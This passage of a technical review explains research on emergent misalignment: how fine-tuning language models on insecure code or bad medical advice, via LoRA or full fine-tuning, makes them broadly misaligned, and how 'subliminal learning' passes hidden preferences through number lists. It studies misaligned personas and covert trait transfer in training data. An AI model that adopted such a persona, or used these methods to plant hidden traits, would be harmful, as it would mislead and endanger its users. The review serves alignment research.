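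As loss falls from the top of the table to the bottom, the LoRA runs' misalignment in prose rises and then falls. An adapter that has barely learned the task is harmless, one that has learned it moderately well is the most misaligned, and one that fits it closely is less misaligned. Full fine-tuning doesn't fit this pattern. At a loss of 0.159, its prose rate was about 3%, while the LoRA runs on either side of it in the table had rates of 8% and 20%. So how far each method has trained probably doesn't fully explain the difference between them.

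Drake and Eberstadt also say that higher ranks learn the narrow skill more precisely. The losses support this, but the last column hardly does. At 10⁻⁵, both ranks produced code that was insecure about 10% of the time, and the rank-64 model gave more insecure answers overall because it wrote more code.

Cundy's curve peaks near rank 50, where Drake and Eberstadt's is falling. The simplest explanation is that Cundy's low-rank adapters were undertrained, like the rank-1 adapter at the lowest learning rate, and undertraining would shift the peak to a higher rank. But the experiments also used different models. Drake and Eberstadt chose the general version of Qwen because the code-specialised one, at least in its base form, tends to answer in code. They also used a plain text format without the model's usual chat markers. Chance could matter too. Drake and Eberstadt's curve has one seed per rank,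 and results from five seeds at rank 32 ranged from 0.1% to 5.5%. Cundy averaged three seeds, but the effect was only about 2%.

With other data, misalignment can increase with rank, so low rank does not always make it worse. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) trained a vision-language model on harmful examples, and the model's misalignment score rose from 39 at rank 8 to 71 at rank 256.

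### Movement along a persona direction

To see what changed inside the model, Drake and Eberstadt computed a persona direction by taking a LoRA-trained model's average activations over its misaligned answers and subtracting the average over its aligned answers. They then measured the shift that each kind of fine-tuning caused in the model's average activations on a fixed set of texts, and calculated the cosine between that shift and the persona direction. A positive cosine means the model moved toward the persona, and a random direction would give about zero.

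| Instruct model trained on insecure code | Cosine, original texts | Cosine, second set of texts |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | +0.17 | −0.03 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | +0.05 | −0.08 |
| Full fine-tuning | −0.10 | −0.21 |

On the original texts, LoRA moved the instruct model toward the persona and full fine-tuning moved it away. But Drake and Eberstadt had used these same texts to calculate the direction. The second set of texts was the original instruct model's answers to 20 other questions. On that set, every cosine for the instruct model was negative, though the order of the two methods stayed the same. The safe conclusion for the instruct model is that full fine-tuning moved it further from the persona than LoRA did. In the base model, LoRA produced movement toward the persona on both sets.

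Full fine-tuning on secure code also moved the instruct model away from the persona, on average almost as much as insecure code did (−0.065 against −0.073, on the original texts). The shift therefore seems to be a general effect of fully fine-tuning this model on code. It doesn't show that the model learned to write insecure code without the persona.

There is better evidence that the direction affects behaviour. Drake and Eberstadt added it to the activations of models that shared only their pretraining with the model it came from, and 2.8% of answers were misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for a random direction. However, adding it to the original instruct model produced no misaligned answers out of 800. A second vector, which they built by prompting the instruct model to be evil, made 11.5% of answers misaligned at the same strength. The model evidently has more than one direction that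 can make it misaligned, and the one from insecure code has that effect only in some versions of the model.

### Bad medical advice misaligns the model under both methods

The choice of method mattered much less when Drake and Eberstadt changed the data. They used 7,049 examples of harmful medical advice from *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, along with matching examples of good advice. The table shows one run per condition.

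| Misaligned answers, instruct model (%) | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.75 | 0.12 |
| Bad medical advice | 25.1 | 22.1 |
| Good medical advice | 0.25 | 1.00 |

Full fine-tuning produces emergent misalignment when the training data is medical advice but not when it is code, while LoRA produces it with both. Any explanation has to account for this difference.

Drake and Eberstadt call their explanation "distance × capacity", although they give no formula. Distance is how far the natural way of learning a task lies from broad misalignment, and capacity is how much freedom the training setup gives the model to build something new. Harmful medical advice is close to broad misalignment, so a model that learns to give it becomes misaligned under either method. Insecure code is further away, and full fine-tuning gives the model enough freedom to learn the coding habit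 separately. Low-rank LoRA gives it too little freedom to do this, so the easiest way to fit the data is to strengthen a misaligned persona the model already has.

The second half of this is close to Cundy's hypothesis. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, also proposed that fine-tuning amplifies misaligned personas because they lower the training loss. They found that GPT-4o became misaligned when 25% of the health advice it was trained on was incorrect, but with code it took 75%. This fits the idea that advice is closer to misalignment, though they suggest that how they generated the data could explain code's weaker effect.

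### Ruling out simpler explanations

Medical advice may cause more misalignment because it is more obviously harmful. To test this, Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned the model on two more datasets, risky financial advice and advice on extreme sports, and had the harmfulness of all four datasets rated separately.

| Dataset | Rated harm-explicitness | Misaligned after full fine-tuning (%) | Size of loss slope after training |
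|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 38.1 | 0.1 | 0.004 |
| Bad medical advice | 48.0 | 21.7 | 0.150 |
| Risky financial advice | 53.1 | 13.9 | 0.130 |
| Extreme-sports advice | 66.1 | 6.4 | 0.106 |

Among the three advice datasets, misalignment fell as the harm became more explicit. But the least explicit dataset overall had the least effect, so explicitness alone can't explain the results.

Another possible explanation is that full fine-tuning avoids the persona because it is free to make large weight changes. To test this, Drake and Eberstadt penalised the squared distance from the original weights, using three penalty strengths. Misalignment after training on insecure code stayed between 0.6% and 1.1%. However, the penalty also stopped the model from learning the task. The insecure share of its code fell from 9.9% to 1.1% at the weakest penalty and to zero at the other two, so the test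 gives little information about what learning to write insecure code would do.

Misalignment never exceeded 0.75% at the eight points measured during full fine-tuning, which is good evidence that full fine-tuning doesn't strengthen the persona early on and suppress it later. The first measurement was at step 11, when most answers were still prose, so a switch to code can't explain why no early peak was seen.

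The full fine-tuning run is weaker evidence that the model built a separate coding habit. At the end of the run, 10.8% of the model's code was insecure, but so was 9.7% of the code from the model trained on secure examples. A later measurement over three seeds found a clearer gap, 19.5% against 13.7%, so the fully fine-tuned models did learn something about insecure code, but not much.

### Whether the persona lowers the loss

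The most direct test of the account uses the slope of the training loss along the persona direction. If h is the model's activations and p is the persona direction, then

slope = the rate of change of loss(h + εp) as ε increases from zero

A negative slope means that a small push toward the persona helps the model predict the training answers. Before fine-tuning, the slope on insecure code was −0.52 for the persona direction and about zero for a random direction. After full fine-tuning, the slope for the persona direction was −0.004, so a push toward the persona no longer helped.

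The account predicts this, but the slope for secure code before fine-tuning was −0.37. Most of the benefit is therefore unrelated to security flaws. The direction came from a model trained on code, so it may partly encode something that all the code examples share. Only the difference between −0.52 and −0.37 supports the idea that a misaligned persona helps with insecure code in particular.

The slopes after full fine-tuning, shown in the last column of the table above, rank the four datasets in the same order as misalignment does. This would happen by chance one time in 24, and Drake and Eberstadt describe the result as tentative. They also measured the slopes on models that had already been trained, when one could test the models for misalignment directly.

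Interventions during training support part of the account. Blocking the persona direction reduced misalignment from insecure code under LoRA, as did a training prompt that presented the code as a legitimate security exercise. But steering the model away from the persona during full fine-tuning on medical advice increased misalignment.

### Where the account is weakest

The account depends on how far each dataset is from misalignment, which Drake and Eberstadt could hardly measure. Their estimate of how much further away insecure code is than medical advice has a confidence interval of 0.0002 to 0.036, which barely excludes zero. They treat distance as an intuition and rely on the loss slopes as evidence. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) found that medical, sports and financial advice datasets cluster together, generally far from insecure code. This is evidence that code and advice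 differ, but not that advice is closer to misalignment.

The account's one successful prediction was that bad medical advice would misalign the model under LoRA. This result was already likely, because *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* had shown that a low-rank adapter could misalign a 32-billion-weight Qwen model.

The results for smaller models are harder to explain. Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion weights were misaligned at most about 2% of the time after LoRA training on insecure code, whatever the rank. If a lack of capacity pushes a model toward the persona, one might expect smaller models to be more affected. Drake and Eberstadt answer that the persona doesn't lower the loss on insecure code in the 7-billion-weight model, where the slope is close to zero. But the slope for medical advice was also small in that model, at 0.013, and full fine-tuning on medical advice misaligned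 it about 24% of the time. They attribute that misalignment to the direct route, in which learning the task leads to misalignment without any shortcut. Because the account allows two routes, it can accommodate most results after the fact.

The timing of misalignment raises another doubt. If the persona is an easy way to learn the task, misalignment should appear while the model is learning it. Schreiber and Goldstein saved checkpoints of their LoRA models throughout training on insecure code. In the runs that ended in misalignment, the models had learned 93% of the task on average by the last checkpoint at which they were not significantly more misaligned than the controls. Small early changes could have escaped detection, and these were different models. Still, the result fits better with the view that continued training produces misalignment. For GPT-4o, cutting the learning rate to 3%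 of the default removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of task performance.

GPT-4o could be a counterexample to the account. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI also misaligned it with insecure code, but in describing the experiment they don't say whether they used full fine-tuning. If they used LoRA or something similar, there is no conflict. If they trained every weight, insecure code may be closer to misalignment in GPT-4o than in Qwen2.5. Drake and Eberstadt offer this explanation only as a hypothesis because they can't measure it.

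*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that, across research on emergent misalignment, each explanation is based on its own mix of data, models and training setups, so researchers can't use the results to choose between explanations. Drake and Eberstadt's comparison is unusually well controlled, but it covers one model family. When they tried LoRA on Gemma-2-27B, a Google model, it learned to write about twice as much insecure code as its control, but misalignment rose only from 0.5% to 1.7%, which was not quite statistically significant.

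To test the difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning on another model, researchers need one that LoRA clearly misaligns. Drake and Eberstadt would try Llama 3 next, but Schreiber and Goldstein's results suggest that this may be difficult. LoRA on insecure code misaligned Llama-3.1-70B on only one of two seeds and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on neither.

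## Bad medical advice: why the general solution is learned before the narrow one

Drake and Eberstadt found that bad medical advice misaligned Qwen2.5-32B about as often under full fine-tuning as under LoRA, so being able to change every weight did not confine the harm to medicine. A model could fit the same training data with a general solution, giving harmful answers on all sorts of subjects, or a narrow one, giving them only on medicine. Training reaches the general solution by default, and the researchers who built the medical dataset have tried to work out why.

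### Three datasets of bad advice

Fine-tuning on insecure code works poorly for studying emergent misalignment in open models. After this training, only 6% of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's answers were misaligned, and 33% were incoherent. Turner, Soligo and colleagues therefore built three text datasets for *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), using GPT-4o to write harmful replies to ordinary questions about medicine, money and extreme sports. One reply, reproduced in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, wrongly tells a would-be blood donor that starting an exercise routine disqualifies them.

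Turner and colleagues fine-tuned nine Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, and every model became misaligned whichever dataset it was trained on. Larger models were slightly more affected, and Gemma models were less affected than the others.

| Model and training | Misaligned answers | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, insecure code | 6% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, advice | 18–39% | over 99% |
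| Llama with 1 billion weights, advice | up to 9% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, advice, full fine-tuning | up to 36% | over 98% |
| Gemma-3-12B, advice, full fine-tuning | about 10% | over 98% |

Most of the misaligned answers had nothing to do with the training topic. After training on sports advice, for example, 90% of them were not about sport. Bad advice also causes misalignment far more consistently than insecure code, which has little effect on most open models.

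The last two rows of the table test Turner and colleagues' idea that LoRA might push a model toward general misalignment by restricting the update to low rank. Full fine-tuning has no such restriction, and it still misaligned both models, although Gemma needed three passes through the data.

Since GPT-4o wrote all three datasets, something in its style might have caused the misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained models on chemistry answers people had posted on a question-and-answer site. The most downvoted answers produced broad misalignment, so the effect doesn't require machine-written text. The most upvoted answers also produced some misalignment, but less.

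### Misalignment from a rank-1 adapter

Turner and colleagues then looked for the smallest change that still misaligns a model. They trained a single rank-1 adapter on one MLP matrix in layer 24 of Qwen2.5-14B, which has 48 layers. At rank 1, LoRA's matrix A is a single row, a, and B is a single column, b. The matrix's output at each token becomes

output = W0h + α(a·h)b

where h is the matrix's input at that token. The product a·h is just a number, so the adapter adds the fixed vector b in an amount that depends on the input. If a·h is 2 at one token and 0.1 at another, the adapter adds 20 times as much of b at the first token. The matrix they chose writes directly into the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. The adapter is therefore a steering vector of variable strength.

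With a higher learning rate and a larger α than usual, this one adapter made 9.5% of answers misaligned after training on sports advice, 16% after medical advice and 21.5% after financial advice. Over 99.5% of answers stayed coherent.

Such an adapter could in principle learn the narrow solution if a·h were large on medical text and close to zero elsewhere. The researchers looked for such a filter in a model with nine rank-1 adapters, trained on medical advice. They used the nine values of a·h to classify answers as medical or not and as misaligned or not, with only 60–69% accuracy. Two of the adapters seemed to specialise in harmful medical content and six in harmful content generally. The model had therefore learned something specific to medicine as well as the general solution.

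Turner and colleagues also reported a phase transition, a point in training where the adapter's direction turns sharply. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested this by training Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. The model became misaligned both with one rank-1 adapter and with rank-32 adapters throughout the model. But a sharp turn appeared only once, around step 200, and did not consistently accompany changes in behaviour.

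In the same experiment, 40 safe examples at first seemed to undo the misalignment and protect the model from further risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, risky advice could misalign the model again.

### A shared direction, within limits

If a single vector can misalign a model, different fine-tuned models might all rely on a similar one. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo, Turner and colleagues calculated a misalignment direction for Qwen2.5-14B using the method Drake and Eberstadt later used for their persona direction. With this direction added, up to 50% of the original model's answers were misaligned.

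They also ablated the direction, which means removing it from the activations. If r is the direction scaled to length 1, ablation replaces each activation h with

h − (h·r)r

so that nothing remains along r. In the nine-adapter medical model, ablating each layer's own direction cut misalignment from 11.25% to 0%. Using one direction for all layers cut it to 1%. That single direction also cut misalignment from 20.2% to 4.5% in a model trained on sports advice with 336 higher-rank adapters. It therefore transferred to a different dataset and a much larger update.

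The vector b that a rank-1 adapter learns has a cosine of only 0.04 with this direction, but adding each separately to the original model produced changes in later layers that had a cosine of 0.42. Vectors that look unrelated can evidently have similar effects in later layers, as the steering vectors for out-of-context reasoning did.

Later work suggests that the shared direction is limited to similar datasets. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* found a cosine similarity of 0.77 between the directions for medical and financial advice in the open model Olmo-3.1-32B, but −0.04 between those for medical advice and insecure code. Ablating the medical model's own direction cut its misalignment from 4.48% to 1.30%, while ablating the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.28%.

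Format accounts for some of the difference between datasets. With the same content, the code format produced about half as much misalignment on average as the advice format.

Even the advice datasets may have less in common than they first appeared to. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, which can make unrelated directions look similar. When Drake and Eberstadt corrected for this, the cosine similarity between the financial and sports directions fell from 0.57 to 0.04.

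### Training a model to be harmful only about medicine

After ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, a model answered medical questions badly about 60% of the time and gave misaligned answers to general questions about 40% of the time. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) tried to produce the bad medical advice without the general misalignment.

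Mixing in good advice on other subjects did not teach the model to give bad advice only about medicine. The model still became generally misaligned when only a sixth of the examples were bad medical advice. Reducing that share to about a twelfth removed the general misalignment, but the model then gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

What did work was a KL penalty on other subjects:

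total loss = loss on bad medical advice + λ × KL divergence from the original model on other subjects

To get text for the penalty, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each medical question, with its good and bad answers, as a parallel example in another field, such as finance. The penalty covered both kinds of answer, so the model had to leave the probabilities of good and bad financial advice as they were.

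With a large enough λ, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. With a smaller λ, some models only appeared to have learned the narrow solution. Scaling up their weight changes after training brought the general misalignment back, so they had learned the general solution in a suppressed form.

Soligo and colleagues trained narrow solutions with a steering vector, a rank-1 adapter and a rank-32 adapter, all in layer 24. With the steering vector, the frozen layers after it must supply the condition that limits the harm to medicine, as they did for the trigger in the backdoor task. The narrow solution therefore doesn't require many trainable weights.

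Training repeatedly on very few examples, about 4 for a rank-1 adapter and 15–25 for a rank-32 one, also produced narrow solutions. These models gave bad medical advice much less often, and some gave all their misaligned answers in Mandarin.

### How the general solution wins

The researchers compared each narrow solution with a general one of the same form. One measure was efficiency, or how low the training loss gets for an update of a given size. They multiplied each finished update θ by a range of factors s and measured the loss at each resulting size, s‖θ‖. The general solutions usually reached a lower minimum loss than the narrow ones, and did so at a smaller size.

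They measured stability by adding noise to each trained vector or matrix x:

x′ = √(1 − ε²)x + εy

Here y is perpendicular to x, and ε sets the amount of noise. At ε = 0.6, for example, x′ is 0.8x + 0.6y. For every form of update and every noise level, the loss rose more for the narrow solution than for the general one.

The third measure was influence on text like that used in pretraining, and general misalignment again had the greater effect. In a related comparison, the general solution moved the model's outputs about twice as far from the original model's as the narrow solution did, measured by KL divergence. This was true even on medical questions, where the narrow solution also changes the model's behaviour. General misalignment may therefore lie along a direction that the later layers respond to unusually strongly.

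Some of the difference in loss is unsurprising. The narrow models had to satisfy an extra penalty during training, so one would expect them to fit the medical data less well. Removing the penalty is a better test. When Soligo and colleagues did this and kept training on bad medical advice, the narrow steering vectors and adapters both became generally misaligned. So the problem isn't just that training fails to find the narrow solution. Even when training starts there, it can lower the loss by moving to the general one. (Adding the penalty to a generally misaligned model eventually made it narrow.)

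Zhang and colleagues looked for a better-aligned solution by changing the learning-rate schedule, including schedules in which the rate repeatedly rises and falls. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on financial advice with LoRA and searched for pairs of runs in which the one with the lower training loss was better aligned. The few differences they found shrank as they tested the models on more questions.

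Soligo and colleagues updated a single layer in all three of their main comparisons, though adapters in every layer gave similar results. According to Drake and Eberstadt, the paper's appendix on full fine-tuning shows that emergent misalignment also appears in Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-3-12B when every weight can change. Low-rank updates are therefore not necessary for emergent misalignment on the advice datasets. This does not establish that the general solution is more efficient or stable under full fine-tuning, because that would require a fully fine-tuned narrow model for comparison.

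### The cost of a condition

Soligo and colleagues suggest that the narrow solution has a higher loss because it has to detect whether a question is medical, whereas a generally harmful model can give bad advice regardless of subject. Mistakes in detection can add a lot to the loss, because the loss on an answer is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives that answer, and −log p becomes very large as p approaches zero. The numbers below are made up for illustration.

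| Solution | Probability of the bad medical answer | Average probability | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.90 on every question | 0.900 | 0.105 |
| Narrow | 0.95 on 95% of questions, 0.01 on the rest | 0.903 | 0.279 |

The narrow model gives the training answers slightly more probability on average, yet its loss is more than twice as high.

Even slight uncertainty about whether a question is medical can raise the narrow model's loss. If a model is only 95% sure that a question about a sore jaw is medical, it has to give the bad answer a little less probability than a generally harmful model would. This answers the possible objection that language models recognise medical questions easily, and could treat every doubtful case as medical without becoming harmful on unrelated subjects such as dinner guests. The explanation is still a hypothesis, but if it is right, most of the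 narrow model's extra loss should come from questions that are not obviously medical.

This account depends more on the data than on which weights are trained. Extra trainable weights might make the condition more accurate, but even a perfect condition would only match the general solution's loss, because no training example rewards good advice on other subjects. But the same reasoning applies to insecure code, where full fine-tuning produced much less misalignment than LoRA, so the difficulty of learning a condition can't be the whole explanation.

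The general solution is also partly conditional. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* measured how far 822 test prompts were from the training prompts in the original model's activations. The further a prompt was from the training prompts, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models that were simply told to be evil showed almost no such pattern on average.

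### Overlapping features

The comparison of loss and stability doesn't explain why a model has such a convenient direction for general harm. One possible reason is superposition. A network represents more features than its activations have dimensions, so the features' directions overlap, and changing one feature disturbs others (*Spectral Superposition* (2026)). For example, if the directions for "harmful medical advice" and "harmful in general" have a cosine of 0.3, pushing the activations 10 units along the medical direction also moves them 3 units along the general one.

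Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to emergent misalignment in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*. They found that how close the training data's features are to harmful ones predicts whether misalignment emerges.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives evidence that a shared structure exists before any harmful fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-14B processed the same answers after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and after one describing the speaker as cautious. The differences in activations gave a four-dimensional subspace for each of four fields, including code. These subspaces overlapped by 0.51 on average, on a scale where identical subspaces score 1 and random ones score about 0.0008. Adding the shared part to the original model caused up to 45.4% of its answers to be misaligned.

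Feature geometry is a property of the pretrained model, so it does not depend on which weights a developer then trains. The choice of weights could still affect how far training moves the model along each feature, but Drake and Eberstadt note that Minegishi and colleagues' account does not make the breadth of misalignment depend on the fine-tuning method.

### A lower bound on spillover

Gradient overlap depends on which weights are trained. In *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues use this overlap to prove that fine-tuning on a few examples must sometimes change a model's behaviour on other inputs. They define spillover as half the average squared change in the model's output on another set of inputs.

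Each step of gradient descent is a combination of the gradients at the training examples. If the weights move only a little, the whole update is close to a combination of the starting gradients. Let v be any such combination with length 1. Moving the weights by v changes the output at another input x′ by about ∇f(x′)·v. The overlap γ is the smallest typical size of this change:

γ² = minimum over v of the average over x′ of (∇f(x′)·v)²

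The theorem, for a model whose outputs are not rescaled, is then

spillover ≥ c × (γ‖r‖/σ)²

where r is the list of starting errors on the training examples, c is a constant, and σ is the most that a weight change of length 1 can move the training outputs. To correct errors of size ‖r‖, the weights have to move by at least about ‖r‖/σ, and each unit of that movement changes the other outputs by at least γ.

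In the earlier example with weights w1 and w2, trained on (1, 1) with target 2, freezing w2 changes the overlap as follows.

| Trained weights | γ² for input (1, 0) | Change in output at (1, 0) | γ² for input (0, 1) | Change in output at (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Only w1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Freezing w2 increases spillover to one input and eliminates it for the other. Training fewer weights can therefore make a trait spread more or less, depending on which input is used to test for it.

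Awasthi and colleagues always trained every weight of their models, which were linear models and small networks trained on synthetic data. Spillover closely followed the overlap. A penalty on weight changes made the weights move much less, but large overlaps still produced large spillover. Outputs could also change more for inputs further from the training data than for nearby ones. That differs from the pattern in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, which measured distance in a language model's activations rather than its raw inputs.

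The theorem may not be very informative about training on 6,000 examples of medical advice. It assumes squared error and small weight changes. The bound also gets weaker as the number of examples grows, because γ is a minimum over all combinations of gradients. Finally, the theorem counts any change in the outputs, harmful or not.

Nadaf's measurements suggest that harmless data can overlap with harmful behaviour as much as harmful data does. Nadaf compared the first training step on various texts with the change in weights that would most increase the model's preference for misaligned answers. The cosine between the two was 0.019 for insecure code, 0.023 for harmless chat and nearly zero for a random direction. Insecure code scored higher than the same code presented as teaching material, but only by about 7% of their shared baseline.

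Some overlap measures do distinguish between datasets. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) measured how far fine-tuning moves a model's weights along the directions that matter most for its safe behaviour, using two models with 1.7 and 3 billion weights. Under full fine-tuning, bad medical advice and risky financial advice overlapped with these directions about as much as openly harmful data did, and harmless datasets overlapped much less.

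### Do the models share attention heads?

Even if separately trained models share a misalignment direction, they might produce it through different parts of the network. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, tested whether the models use different attention heads, the units of an attention layer that each copy information between tokens differently. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on each of the three advice datasets, using rank-32 LoRA on the attention and MLP matrices.

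For each fine-tuned model, the researchers copied the output of one attention head at a time into the original model and measured how far this moved that model's activations toward the misalignment direction. Of the 368 heads tested, three ranked in the top five for all three fine-tuned models. If five heads were picked at random for each model, the chance of even one appearing in all three sets would be less than one in a thousand.

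They then replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with those of the original model while it wrote answers.

| Misaligned answers (%) | Medical | Financial | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 38.9 | 50.7 | 41.7 |
| Top five heads replaced | 22.9 | 12.5 | 11.1 |
| Five random heads from the same layers replaced | 33.5 | 55.3 | 42.6 |

The heads contribute to misalignment, though in the medical model more than half of it remained. Haseeb and Tahir also swapped the outputs of the three shared heads between models. These recovered 59–119% of the original heads' effect on the model's preference for misaligned answers, so the heads are partly interchangeable.

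The replacement and swapping tests used only nine prompts, and each dataset had one training run. The medical model also generated the example answers that Haseeb and Tahir used to find the directions, which could make the three models look more alike than they are.

The experiment also does not identify which weight changes cause the misalignment. A head's output can change because its own weights changed or because its inputs from earlier layers did. All three models used the same LoRA setup, so the heads they share could come from the pretrained network or from the way LoRA changes it. Tracing the heads in fully fine-tuned models would help to show which.

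## Number sequences that carry a hidden preference

In subliminal learning, a model acquires a trait from training data that show no sign of it, unlike bad medical advice, which contains the harm the model learns. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025, using lists of numbers. In 2026, several groups disagreed about whether it occurs only with LoRA.

### From a prompt about cats to a preference for cats

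Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, follow Cloud and colleagues' procedure closely. It has five steps:

1. The researchers tell a language model, the teacher, that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time. They put this in the system prompt, the text that comes before a conversation.
2. They ask the teacher to continue short lists of random three-digit numbers.
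3. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining lists. The student never sees the prompt about cats.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings and count the answers that name a cat.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, using OpenAI's undisclosed fine-tuning method. With the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they used rank-8 LoRA, and only preferences for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes transferred.

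The numbers can carry a preference because the prompt slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes. Simon Schrodi and colleagues traced the signal to "divergence tokens", the few positions where teachers with different favourite animals would write different numbers. When the researchers left those positions out of the training loss, the effect mostly disappeared.

Cloud and colleagues also argued that a student with the same starting weights as its teacher should move toward the teacher, whatever the training data are about. The core of the argument is short. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small change δ. On an input x, their outputs then differ by about ∇f(x)·δ. With a squared-error loss, one training step changes the student's weights by

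Δw = η × (∇f(x)·δ) × ∇f(x)

and so

Δw·δ = η × (∇f(x)·δ)² ≥ 0

The step never moves the student away from the teacher, but it may bring it only slightly closer. The guarantee also requires every weight to be trainable. If some are frozen, the error still reflects all of δ while the step uses only part of the gradient, so the product can be negative. The experiments found that LoRA transfers a trait better than full fine-tuning, but the theory gives no reason to expect this.

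A shared starting point helps but isn't essential. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many students based on Pythia-160M, a small open model, and compared each with control students. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students favoured the teacher's animal more than every control did, typically by 35 percentage points over their matched control. When the models had been pretrained from different starting weights with the data in a different order, 19% of students did, typically by less than one point.

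### An inverted U against rank

Nief and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 number lists per animal, at LoRA ranks from 1 to 512 and with full fine-tuning. They averaged over six sets of lists, because results varied much more between sets than between training runs on the same set.

| Answers naming the animal (%) | Untrained | Rank 1 | Rank 8 | Rank 64 | Rank 128 | Rank 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
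| Cat | 9.5 | 15.4 | 39.0 | 10.6 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Owl | 1.3 | 0.6 | 10.9 | 21.4 | 13.5 | 0.9 |
| Wolf | 8.9 | 1.2 | 20.8 | 46.3 | 37.1 | 10.3 |
| Eagle | 4.7 | 10.3 | 22.8 | 35.3 | 71.9 | 6.5 |

For each of these animals, transfer first rose and then fell as the LoRA rank increased. A preference for dolphins did not transfer at any rank, and no preference transferred under full fine-tuning. Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA.

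They also found that the effect depends heavily on the system prompt. Qwen's default prompt gives its name and maker and calls it a helpful assistant. The next table covers rank-32 students of a wolf-loving teacher. It shows how often they named wolves when the prompts in training and testing matched and when they did not.

| Prompt during training | Tested with Qwen prompt (%) | Tested with ChatGPT prompt (%) | Tested with empty prompt (%) |
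|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4 | 19.9 | 12.9 |
| ChatGPT | 0.7 | 95.7 | 13.0 |
| Empty | 2.3 | 18.8 | 16.0 |

The two large effects appear only where the prompts match, so a developer who tests a model under a different prompt could miss the trait. Matching is not a strict rule, though. Rank-128 owl students named owls in 13.5% of answers when the familiar text was in the system prompt, and in 57.9% when it came at the start of the user's message. The name in the prompt also has effects that are hard to predict. Replacing "Qwen" with "Claude" in both training and testing raised the best result for wolves to 75.8% and cut the result for cats to below 3% at every rank.

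To locate the trait, Nief and colleagues switched the LoRA adapters on and off at individual tokens while the student answered. Most of the effect remained when the adapters were on only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt, and it nearly vanished when they were on everywhere except that word. At that word, the adapters for the MLP matrices in the first half of the network were enough. When the system prompt was empty, the effect depended instead on the markers that separate the turns of a conversation, and fine-tuning without those markers removed it.

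They think the early layers add a vector carrying the preference when processing a token that appeared in every training example. Copying the MLP outputs into an untrained model reproduced the preference at many positions in the text, but not at the last token before the answer. Later attention layers apparently have to pick up the signal and pass it on.

### A steering vector in the teacher and the student

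Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, reached a similar conclusion by studying the teacher. They averaged the change the animal prompt makes to the teacher's activations and treated the result as a steering vector. When they added this vector to a model with no animal prompt, the model's number lists transferred the preference, and when they removed it from a prompted teacher, the lists transferred almost nothing. The student's activations moved in a direction similar to the vector during training, and undoing that movement removed over half of the preference.

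This account fits the earlier finding that a LoRA adapter trained on risky choices or codenamed cities acts much like one constant vector. It also implies that a preference for an animal should not transfer if steering with that animal's vector can't change the model's favourite. Across 16 animals, steering success and preference transfer had a correlation of 0.75. Steering failed completely for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, and none of these preferences transferred.

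Blank and colleagues agreed with Nief and colleagues that full fine-tuning does not transfer the preference, but the two groups disagreed about the optimiser. In Blank and colleagues' experiments, plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses one learning rate for every weight, failed to transfer the preference because a few LoRA weights had very large gradients and dominated the updates. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, rescales the step for each weight, so the weaker, more consistent signal can also affect the updates. Nief and colleagues, however, had found that SGD worked about as well as AdamW, a common variant of Adam.

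### Tuning the learning rate at each rank

Nief and colleagues used the same learning rate, 2 × 10⁻⁴, for every rank. They also set LoRA's constant α equal to the rank r, so the scaling factor α/r is 1 and the update is a plain sum of r terms. At the same learning rate, one term usually changes a layer less than 256 terms do, so a rank-1 adapter needs a higher learning rate to learn as much.

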